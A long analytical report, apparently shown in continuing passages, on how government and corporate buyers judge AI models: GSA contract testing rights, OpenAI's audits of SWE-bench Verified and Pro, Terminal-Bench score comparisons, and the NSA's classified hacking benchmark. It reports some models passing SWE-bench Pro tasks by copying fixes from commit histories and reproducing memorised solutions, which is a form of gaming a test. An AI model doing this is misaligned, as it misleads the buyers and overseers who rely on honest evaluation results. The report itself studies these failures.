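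The memo allows agencies to request some internal evaluations, such as a developer's bias results and the method behind them. However, Vought wants these extra requests to focus on matters directly relevant to the two principles. Some overlap with capability is unavoidable. An assistant that misstates what a case file contains is both untruthful and bad at its job, so our agency could reasonably ask how often that happens. An agency would have a harder time using M-26-04 to justify asking how well a model writes software.

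Agencies normally use the disclosures to decide whether a model complies, but under a footnote in the memo they may also use them to rate competing offers if the solicitation names the relevant factors. Our agency could award points for measured error rates on long documents, with a description of how the vendor measured them. The footnote could matter more than the list itself, because a vendor that would lose points for a thin answer has a reason to give a fuller one. The agency has to name these factors when it writes the solicitation, before it has seen any offers.

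Vought also advises agencies, where practicable, not to compel vendors to disclose "sensitive technical data, such as specific model weights". Weights are clearly sensitive, since anyone who obtained them could run the model. A test score does not carry that risk, and I see nothing in the wording that clearly protects one. But weights are the memo's only example, and a developer could argue that its internal tests are sensitive too, much as Anthropic argued in November that the causes of its speed-up were. The memo gives the contracting officer, the official who handles the purchase, no criteria for judging such a claim.

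### When the seller did not build the model

Agencies often buy models through resellers or as part of a larger software product. The company making the offer may have no evidence from the developer beyond the public card. Vought acknowledges that more information is generally available closer to the developer, and that what an agency can learn through a distributor depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. He still requires agencies to obtain enough information to judge compliance. He asks them to take these "nuances" into account, which leaves open what an agency should do when the developer declines to help.

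A reseller may also have changed the model by adding its own filters or instructions or by training it further. The scores on the developer's card then describe a somewhat different product from the one being sold. Agencies may ask the reseller to disclose such changes, but someone would have to test the finished product to find out how they affected performance.

### Trying models before choosing

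The agency can do some of that testing itself before it signs a contract. In 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs central purchasing for the federal government, opened a shared platform called USAi. GSA describes it as a secure environment where government employees can explore models "prior to making procurement decisions". In June 2026, GSA's deputy administrator said more than 25 agencies were using it and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year (Bordoloi, 2026). The platform has been free, but GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* reports that GSA planned to charge agencies for it from fiscal year 2027, which began in October.

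Letting staff try a model is not the same as evaluating it. Staff would soon notice if an assistant wrote clumsy letters, but because nobody is counting mistakes, they would probably miss the difference between an assistant that makes a serious mistake in 8% of its summaries and one that does so in 5%.

In March 2026 GSA partnered with the Commerce Department's AI testing centre at NIST to make such testing more systematic. The centre, then called CAISI and now CAISSI, also tests models before their release. According to GSA's announcement, the centre agreed to supply tools and advice to help GSA evaluate advanced models, "select and interpret benchmarks", and run hands-on tests in real federal workflows. The work includes guidelines for assessing a system before deployment and tools for measuring its performance afterwards, according to ExecutiveGov. FedScoop reported that the two agencies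 also planned checklists that others could adopt.

Workflow tests let an agency choose the tasks, which even a very detailed model card leaves to the developer. Our agency could take several hundred closed case files, have experienced staff write down what a good summary of each should include, and run every candidate model on them with the same instructions. Because the files were never public, the developers are unlikely to have trained on them. The results would also apply to the product as the agency would use it, including a reseller's filters if the test included them. NIST similarly describes the aim as measuring performance, security and functionality "within real-world user workflows". But building such a test takes staff time, and an agency in a hurry can still buy based on the model card.

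NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, a programme of blind tests, offers a source of evidence besides the vendor and the agency itself. A forensic laboratory might learn something from the programme's first image-analysis tests, but they would be little help in judging how well a model summarises case files. The programme is voluntary, so a buyer may find no result for the model it is considering.

### The right to test after signing

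GSA has also written a standard contract clause for AI purchases. The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), let the government run automated assessments of a purchased system "at any time using its own benchmarks". The contractor had to supply the tools and interfaces for these tests, which would run on the same system that government staff used. The government did not have to share the results with the contractor or reveal the test questions and methods, which it owned.

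Here the agency buying the model holds the secret test, so secrecy guards against contamination, but the agency still has to send its questions to a company's servers. The contract offers some protection. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the final clause bans contractors from training models on government data without express authorisation. Test questions that an agency submits would seem to count as government data.

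Under the revised draft that GSA published in June, the government could test without notice and had to disclose its benchmarks only if it cited bias as grounds for acting against a contractor (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The trade group ACT replied in *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) that GSA should describe its benchmarks to vendors at the time of contracting. That seems fair, since vendors could lose business over a bad result. GSA could largely meet the request by following Truong and colleagues and publishing the design of its tests but not the questions.

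GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. It keeps the government's right to test a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government" (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The last category is broad enough to cover capability. The government may also suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had fixed the problem. If the government terminates a contract for cause, the contractor's liability for the cost of removing the system is capped at 25% of the affected order, which would be $500,000 on a $2 million order.

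GSA narrowed other parts of the clause between drafts. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that GSA replaced the detailed neutrality requirements with a duty to use "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. The clause now applies only when an LLM is a "material feature" of the purchase and government data goes directly into it or comes out of it. New GSA solicitations have included the clause since 19 October. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) gives 6 November as the planned date for adding it to GSA's long-running schedule contracts, through which many agencies order. The clause is a "class deviation", a policy that GSA can apply at once and later withdraw or turn into a formal regulation.

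GSA also changed the clause so that a contractor has to pass its duties on only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had argued for this over the summer, writing that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The principle makes sense for protecting data but works less well for evaluation evidence, which the developer holds. A developer that licenses its model to a cloud company and never handles government data may have no duty under the clause to tell the agency anything.

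The contractor between the agency and the developer is still responsible. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that a company building on another company's LLM may depend on the provider for the disclosures it owes the government. The company can show that it vetted its subcontractors by collecting their attestations and existing audit or certification documents. An agency that asks its contractor for evidence may therefore receive the developer's own account, passed on by the contractor.

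### When the developer changes the model

An evaluation covers one version of a model, which the agency may not use for long. In its March draft, GSA asked contractors to make reasonable efforts to give the government access to the old and new models side by side for at least 30 days before a major replacement and 15 days before a minor one. An agency could run an existing test in that time but would hardly have time to design a new one.

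The agency would also need a fairly large test. Suppose staff judge 90% of the old model's summaries acceptable and 86% of the new one's. That drop is worth detecting because it means 40% more bad summaries. But with 200 case files, two equally good models would show a gap that big about one time in five by chance. The agency would need about 500 files for a four-point drop to meet the usual 95% standard of evidence.

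Will reports that the final clause requires the contractor to notify the government within seven days of a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or degrades the performance or truthfulness of the model's answers. The developer is usually best placed to notice degradation because it tests each version before release, but its tests may not resemble the agency's work. A new version could score higher on every test the developer runs and still be worse at summarising case files. The developer could then honestly send no notice, and the agency would find out only from its own tests or from staff complaints.

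Once the model is in use, the agency gets a kind of evidence that no benchmark provides. According to MeriTalk, systems that reason, look up documents or act in several steps must make a summary of their recorded steps available to the government. GSA specifies that this summary is not an explanation of the model's internal reasoning. An official could use it to see, for example, that the system produced a bad document summary because it retrieved the wrong file.

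### Whether buying power can open internal results

In principle, the government could refuse to buy a model unless the developer shared its internal evaluation results. M-26-04 lets agencies request some of these results, on bias and accuracy, and reward vendors that answer well. GSA's March draft went further and would have required contractors to provide existing documentation on request, including "performance metrics" and any other information the government needed to evaluate the system's performance and risks. Contractors would not have had to run new tests, but an agency could have argued that the requirement covered a developer's internal evaluations, since those already exist.

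By June GSA had narrowed that duty. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists a trade-secret exemption among the protections that the revised draft gave contractors. A developer could plausibly call an unpublished benchmark a trade secret, especially if it uses the benchmark to decide how to train its next model. The government kept its right to run its own tests from the first draft through the final clause, but its claim on the developer's test results had weakened within three months.

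The March draft barred the government from revealing contractors' confidential documents unless the law specifically required it. An agency could therefore have used a developer's internal results to choose a supplier, while independent researchers and the public still saw only the system card.

How much an agency loses without a developer's internal results depends on what it is buying. An agency that wants a model to summarise case files can probably learn more by testing it on 500 of its own files than from any score on the developer's research tasks. But if it wants a model to find flaws in software, the developer's internal results may be the most informative ones available when it has to choose, because public tests of hacking skill no longer distinguish between the best models and building a good replacement takes scarce expertise.

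## How companies choose coding models after SWE-bench

The federal rules on what to request from a seller don't apply to private companies, which can choose an AI coding model based on whatever evidence they like. From August 2024 until early 2026, the most convenient evidence was a model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark built from real software fixes. Then OpenAI, which sells coding models, examined the benchmark and concluded that higher scores no longer indicated better programming. It recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 after examining that benchmark too.

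### How SWE-bench sets and scores a task

The tasks come from GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their code. Users report bugs and request features in "issues", and programmers propose changes to the code in "pull requests". *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) explains that the benchmark's builders looked for accepted pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then checked that those tests failed on the old code and passed on the new code.

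A model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the repair, and edits the code without seeing the tests. A program then runs the tests for the repair and regression tests, which check that everything else still works. The model gets credit only if the code passes them all.

Jimenez and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *SWE-bench* (2023) with 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them, or about 45. Some of the others were unfair because the issue was vague or the tests accepted only one particular solution. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers check 1,699 of the tasks, three to a task, and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

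SWE-bench appealed to buyers because it tested ordinary programming work, fixing reported bugs. Developers also routinely quoted their scores when they launched a model, so buyers could compare sellers quickly. Researchers relied on it too. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) describes the SWE-bench family as the "de facto standard" for testing this kind of work.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

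By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's review of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. At least 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had serious faults in the tests or the description.

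In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task asks for a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In 26 more tasks, the tests covered work that the description left out. One of these came from a pull request that fixed three issues in the mathematics library SymPy. The task described only one of them, but the tests checked all three.

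OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are about 16% of the 500. If nobody could solve them fairly, the highest fair score would be around 84%. A table in R&D World (2026) shows that Anthropic reported 95.5% for its Mythos 5 model in June. That score means Mythos 5 failed only 22 or 23 tasks, so it must have passed about 60 of the 82 that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible. Perhaps the engineers underestimated what a good guess can achieve, or perhaps the model had information that wasn't in the issue.

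OpenAI had already found signs of such knowledge in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that the parameter had appeared in about version 4.1 of the software.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models over 15 turns per task: its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of some tasks. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini could reproduce details of the repair, including line numbers. GPT-5 could see the answers and so could have revealed some in its questions, but OpenAI used another model to rule that out in the worst cases. The tests show that the models had memorised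 some tasks, but they don't measure how much memorisation raised each model's score.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI asked other developers to stop reporting Verified scores and to use SWE-bench Pro, a similar benchmark built by the data company Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages. OpenAI's probes had found milder contamination there than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete repair from memory. But the best score on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

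This time an automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and classed 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. The reviewers did not examine the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

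The faults can raise or lower scores, so a buyer can't correct a published score by adding a few points. As in Verified, strict tests and vague instructions caused good work to fail, but other tests were so weak that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers classified weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

Models could also pass without solving the tasks, by copying solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because it found some models doing this. Weak tests and copied answers would both help explain how a model could score 80% on a benchmark with 30% of its tasks broken.

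### A seller as auditor

The 80.3% score was from Anthropic's Mythos 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% in the same June table, so the following month OpenAI was discrediting a test on which its model had recently trailed a competitor's by about 22 points. OpenAI also designed the audit and made the final decision on what counted as broken.

OpenAI's findings are more credible because it had created SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, so both audits meant admitting its own mistakes. It also supported them with a published example of GPT-5.2 reproducing a memorized fix. Artificial Analysis had already turned against Pro, though for a different reason.

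Outsiders can check much of this because the tasks are public. Anyone can open the pylint task and see that the tests require a name the issue doesn't contain. Anyone with access to the models could try similar memory questions. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, reran the public tasks for *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, using the same agent software for every model instead of each developer's own. Repeating the audits in full would be expensive, since the first took at least 828 reviews by engineers and the second 1,430, but a sceptic could check a sample.

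OpenAI now wants the field to move to benchmarks that experts write privately. That would reduce contamination, but it would also make outside checks much harder. The launch page for OpenAI's flagship model, *GPT-6 Astra*, already includes a benchmark called "Internal Database Migration Tasks", on which Astra scores 63.9% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 57.8%. If a third of those tasks had overly strict tests, a buyer would have no way to find out.

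A third party can hold the private tasks instead. Artificial Analysis now gives tests with private questions or answers 45% of the weight in its general index, up from 40%. It also runs FrontierCode 2.0, a private set of 132 coding tasks graded on whether a project's maintainers would accept the model's change. This standard is closer to what an employer wants than passing a test, but Cognition, which developed FrontierCode, sells its own coding agent.

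### A developer's score and an independent rerun

For now, a buyer can compare developers' claims with outside measurements on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public set of 66 tasks that a model carries out through a computer's command line. An earlier version, 2.1, had become so easy that it no longer separated the best models. In Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), the top two models are 0.37 points apart, or a third of one task. Version 4.0 left more room for improvement when Astra appeared in September 2026. The scores below come from OpenAI's launch page, from the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, and from Artificial Analysis, which ran all 66 tasks three times.

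| Source | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 57.9% | 55.8% | 2.1 |
| Snorkel AI | 58.2% | 57.9% | 0.3 |
| Artificial Analysis | 59.1% | 52.0% | 7.1 |

OpenAI does not seem to have inflated its own model's score. Artificial Analysis measured Astra 1.2 points higher than OpenAI did, a difference smaller than the 1.5 points one task is worth. The results differ more for the competitor, which scored almost four points lower in the rerun than in OpenAI's table. The first two rows agree to the decimal on three other models (Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash), which suggests that OpenAI and the leaderboard used some of the same runs, so the two rows may not be independent.

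Results for a developer's own model don't always agree so closely. On version 2.1, OpenAI reported 88.0% for GPT-5.5, while Anthropic got about 81% with a different harness, according to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) itself got 56% for Astra on version 4.0 when it ran the model through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

Snorkel AI gives margins of 2.8 points for Astra and 3.8 for Fable 5.1, but these cover only the variation between runs of the same 66 tasks. A company wants to know how the models would do on other tasks. The 95% margin on each score is then about 12 points, because there are only 66 tasks to generalise from. That is too wide to establish from the table which model is better at this kind of work.

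Terminal-Bench at least corrects its faults publicly. Version 4.0 fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, including two whose solutions had become public and two that the latest models always solved. However, grants from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies that sell models help pay for the leaderboard runs.

A buyer's choice of test can matter far more than who ran it. In OpenAI's own table, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 19.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, far behind Astra, but on DeepSWE, another coding test, it scores 73.8% to Astra's 74.1%. Price can also distinguish models with the same score. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol ties with Astra at 58.2%, but the full run cost about $600 with Sol and $3,300 with Astra.

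### How buyers read the scores

There is little evidence on how buyers use these figures. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) reports interviews with 18 people at the City of Amsterdam, including data scientists, managers and policymakers, about how they select language models. Even the technical staff found leaderboards hard to use and didn't know the common benchmarks. They also said that raw scores would tempt them to pick the top model, even if another worked equally well in practice and suited the city better in other ways. If companies read the Terminal-Bench table that way, they would choose Astra because of a gap that could be due to chance. But a software company may behave differently from a city government choosing models for public services.

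*Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) uses economic theory to analyze how companies choose a model. The buyer can't observe how the developer trained the model, so it has to rely on signals, such as benchmarks and model cards, or screen the candidates itself. The paper describes the buyer's position well but doesn't measure how many companies use either approach.

The idea that companies chose coding models largely by SWE-bench is still an inference from the score's prominence in launch announcements. There is even less reason to assume that they stopped doing so after the audits. Anthropic was still reporting its SWE-bench Verified score in June, four months after OpenAI had asked developers to stop reporting it.

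Some companies run their own tests. On OpenAI's launch page, John Crepezzi of the trading firm Jane Street says that Astra delivers "state-of-the-art performance on our internal coding benchmarks". This is weak evidence about Astra, because OpenAI selected the quotation and it comes without scores, but it does show that a sophisticated buyer thought a private test was worth building.

### What a company's own test can show

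A company could apply the SWE-bench method to its own code, turning fixes its programmers have already made into test tasks. These tasks would resemble its real work and, if the code has stayed private, are unlikely to have been in a model's training data.

The number of tasks decides how much the company can learn. Suppose it gives each model a separate set of 100 tasks, and both succeed about 60% of the time. The standard error of the difference is

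√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.069,

or 6.9 points. By the usual 95% convention, only a gap of about 14 points is clear. With 400 tasks per model the figure is about 7 points, because four times as many tasks only halve the error. Even these numbers are optimistic for planning a test. If one model really is 14 points better, a test with 100 tasks each will give a clear result only about half the time.

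Giving both models the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, because neither can get an easier set by luck. For example, on 100 shared tasks, both models might solve 50, both fail 30, model A alone solve 15, and model B alone solve 5. The totals are then 65 for A and 55 for B. If two equally good models were tested on separate sets of tasks, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in seven. But on shared tasks, the company can set aside the 80 where the models had the same result, since those don't help show which is better, and look at just the 20 where they differed. If the models were equally good, each of those 20 would be like a coin toss, and 20 tosses split 15 to 5 or more unevenly only about 4% of the time, so the company has reasonable evidence that A is better.

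How much a company gains from comparing two models task by task depends on how often their results differ. If they differ on 20% of tasks, the company can distinguish a gap of about 9 percentage points from chance with 100 shared tasks, and a gap of about 4 points with 400. The company has to keep each model's result on every task. Most published tables don't include these results.

A company's own test can have the same faults that OpenAI found. If 30% of the tasks reject every solution, a true 10-point gap between two models shrinks to 7. Someone should therefore read the tests before trusting the scores, and that work is probably the main expense. Artificial Analysis reports that Astra costs $7.09 per coding task at its highest setting, so running 400 tasks once would cost about $2,800.

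The company can spread the cost of preparing the tasks over many purchases because it will often have reason to reuse them. Three of the top four models on Snorkel AI's leaderboard came out within eight days in September, and by late November a different model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, led Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* with 67.2%. But each run exposes the tasks to a developer, so the company will have to replace some of them over time.

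## The US government's classified test of hacking ability

In 2026 the US government began using a classified test to measure how well AI models can hack. Like a company that tests coding models on its own software, the government can keep the tasks secret and still know exactly what they measure. The National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence agency, decides whether a model hacks well enough to need special handling. Developers can then let the government examine that model before other organisations receive it.

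The test comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June and the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). That spring, Anthropic's Mythos model had proved able to carry out cyberattacks. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* traces the order to a fear that an adversary with such a model could exploit flaws in the software of power grids, banks and hospitals faster than anyone could fix them. If American defenders get the model first, they can find and fix some of those flaws.

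### What the order sets up

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced hacking abilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework with developers for reviewing such models.

The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House), the president's science adviser, CISA's director and other military officials. The phrase is ambiguous because it follows a clause about setting the threshold and might refer only to that. The law firm Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), reads it as the power to designate individual models. The order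 names nobody else to apply the threshold, which supports this reading.

A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these organisations together, and they get the model early mainly to protect critical infrastructure, possibly well before the public does. For example, if a developer planned to give a model to several power companies on 1 October, government access could begin on 1 September. The order would not set a date for public release.

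Section 3 also provides that none of this authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a voluntary review could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short to find the risks. A short review is a particular problem for hacking, because testers may need weeks to build a harness that brings out a model's full ability. R&D World reports that the review window had shrunk from 90 days to 30.

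### Compulsory powers outside the order

The bar on licensing applies only to section 3, and the government used other powers over AI companies within weeks of the order. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that the administration forced Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States. OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 after discussions with officials.

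Test results seem to have mattered little in the Anthropic case. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes it as the outcome of a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI, the department's testing centre, had apparently tested the model only days earlier.

A developer can therefore decline the voluntary review without breaking any rule, but it has to consider what else the government might do. Five Democratic senators complained in August about an "ad hoc and unpredictable approach". They argued that customers who feared losing access to American models through a "black-box" process might choose Chinese ones. They asked for an unclassified account of the policy, with a classified annex if necessary, and for a framework set by law.

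### The unpublished framework

A White House official said on 3 August that the agencies had finished the framework on time. The White House would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). Axios pointed out in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the order classifies the benchmarking but not the framework. The framework is supposed to cover matters such as how the government will protect a developer's model from theft and who the trusted partners will be.

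Citing Politico, Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft of the rules and sent joint comments. They asked the White House to let developers keep comparing versions of a model during development without government interference, and it agreed. According to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), developers of open-source models were largely left out of the preview. The rules reportedly apply to proprietary models, so they may have little immediate effect on open-source developers, but those developers could not read rules that their larger competitors helped to shape.

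Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued four federal bodies for the records in Washington on 1 September. Allen (2026) gives the group's reasons in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, arguing that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release products and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or the public. The claim about release goes further than the order's text, which contains no power to block a model, but the government's treatment of Anthropic makes the worry understandable. A White House spokesperson replied that the government need not share information with everyone merely because it is unclassified (TechRadar, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*).

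The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. But on 30 October the government withheld everything it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the letter and the accompanying index, which lists 30 records with 60 pages in total:

- a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July
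- a seven-page draft of an executive order from May, which the government cites as the record on its legal authority
- 28 messages to AI companies, with 46 pages between them, naming the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release.

The government claims that the framework is exempt from disclosure on national security grounds, among others. That exemption protects only properly classified information, so the claim is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's remark and the early reports that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or the unclassified material may have been something else. The government also cites an exemption for internal deliberations, presidential communications and legal advice, which fits a draft better than a finished set of rules.

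A judge can test these claims, but Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on them by 6 November. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director whose office sent the letter, has since lost his job. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, his successor is Kirsten Davies, previously the Defense Department's chief information officer.

The earliest message about trusted partners in the index of withheld records dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework document. Officials were apparently clearing organisations to use at least one covered model before they had finished the rules for doing so. The government also says it drew the partners from confidential customer lists submitted to Cairncross's office.

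### What each party can know

A participating developer knows more than anyone except the government. It has its own test results, can ask whether a model is covered, and learns which partners the government has cleared. Officials may share their assessments with it "as appropriate", but the order gives it no right to see the test tasks or the threshold. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not use it to challenge a designation.

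Over time, a large developer could estimate the threshold. Suppose three of its models score 40%, 50% and 60% on its own hacking test, and the NSA designates only the last. If the two tests measure similar skills, the threshold is between 50% and 60% on the developer's scale. A new company with only one model would learn much less.

The operator of a rural hospital or a local water system might want early access to check its own software. The order says agencies should help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". But the government has published no criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Since it drew the partners from customer lists, an operator that does not already buy from the developer may have no obvious way to become one. An operator that the government did select would get the model, but the order does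 not entitle it to the test results.

The order names both researchers and developers as possible recipients of assessments, but does not specify when sharing would be appropriate. A university researcher without a security clearance would normally have no access to classified results. Without that access, the researcher cannot repeat the test, check whether its tasks resemble real attacks, or compare its scores with public ones.

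The public knows that the test exists and who runs it, but not the threshold, the scores, the participating companies or the covered models, unless a developer chooses to announce that its model is covered. A hospital choosing an AI product in the ordinary way knows no more than the public, so it cannot use the government's best evidence on hacking ability.

### The civilian centre that stopped publishing

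Before the order, CAISI was the main federal body that tested models before release, and as a civilian agency it could share findings with the public. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from the Biden administration and give it access to their major new models before and after release. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Officials soon had the announcement removed from the web, though there is no sign that the companies had withdrawn.

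CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations. It also built DualChem, a chemistry test, with Scale AI. The NSA's test covers only hacking, so testing chemistry is still CAISI's job. As with NIST's blind tests, developers do not see DualChem's questions, but CAISI has to trust Scale to keep them out of the training data it sells.

In June, about a week after Trump signed the order, officials including Cairncross told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented the order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* attributes this to people familiar with the matter, who said the centre was still testing models internally. Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over model testing. A White House spokeswoman said only that the whole administration was working closely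 together.

The agencies finished the framework by August, but the reports did not resume. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) story from 8 November, reports that the centre still has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political officials could alter or mute the findings, while others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

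The halt affected published reports more than the agreements. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic never provided for public transparency about testing. CAISI could publish assessments, but the public had no guarantee of seeing any particular result, so officials could easily stop publication without changing a law or a contract.

FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* describes a bipartisan bill that would establish the centre in law and raise its budget from $10 million to $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the work needs about $100 million. More money would help the centre test more models, but outsiders would benefit only if it could publish again.

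### Results that Britain publishes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), like CAISSI, tests frontier models before release and has no direct regulatory powers. It publishes results from its tests, and some of its findings appear in developers' system cards. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISSI. An American hospital can therefore learn more about an American model's weaknesses from the British government's tests than from those of the US government.

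CAISSI may have made findings that stayed private. AISI is also much larger. Transformer puts its funding at almost six times CAISSI's and its staff at more than three times, while the Associated Press puts its budget at about eight times. Some of the gap in findings probably comes from resources and some from the decision to publish, but the system cards don't show how much each contributed.

The British example shows that a government can test an unreleased model and tell the public something useful while keeping dangerous details private. The institute can report that a model completed a simulated attack, for instance, without publishing the steps. But it does not have to decide which models are "covered", so it has no threshold to keep secret.

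### How much secrecy the test needs

The case for classifying the tasks is strong because they may include working attacks on software flaws that nobody has fixed yet. British practice is consistent with classifying them.

The argument for hiding the threshold is weaker. A developer that knew the threshold could train or test its model so that it scored just below, and a foreign government could learn what the United States considers dangerous. Secrecy works better against foreign governments and smaller companies than against large developers, which are the ones with a reason to aim below the threshold and may be told it or work it out from past designations.

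Publishing the list of trusted partners would show attackers which organisations hold an unreleased model, and it could reveal a developer's customers. The case for keeping the framework secret is weaker. The framework probably includes some security arrangements that would help a thief, but the basic steps of a voluntary review would not. The government says it cannot separate any releasable part from the rest, and outsiders cannot check that without seeing the document. The Congressional Research Service warns that holding models and details of software flaws in one place could make federal systems a target.

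Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* compares the order with drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits. In those fields the government combines published criteria, public comment and records that courts, journalists or outside experts can eventually review. The comparison is imperfect because publishing a hacking task might help someone hack, a risk that publishing a crash test does not carry. It still supports publishing the criteria for trusted partners and the procedure for review, since neither contains any attacks.

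### The case for outside assessors

The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects more to the NSA's double role than to the secrecy. It interprets the order as letting the agency's director both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors.

Errors are likely near any threshold. Suppose the test has 100 tasks, the threshold is 50%, and a model would succeed on 48% of all tasks of that kind. The model would still score 50% or more by chance about 38% of the time, and the NSA would then designate it. Faulty tasks would cause further errors, as they did in both versions of SWE-bench that OpenAI audited. Few people can check the NSA's tasks for such faults, whereas anyone could read the tasks in SWE-bench.

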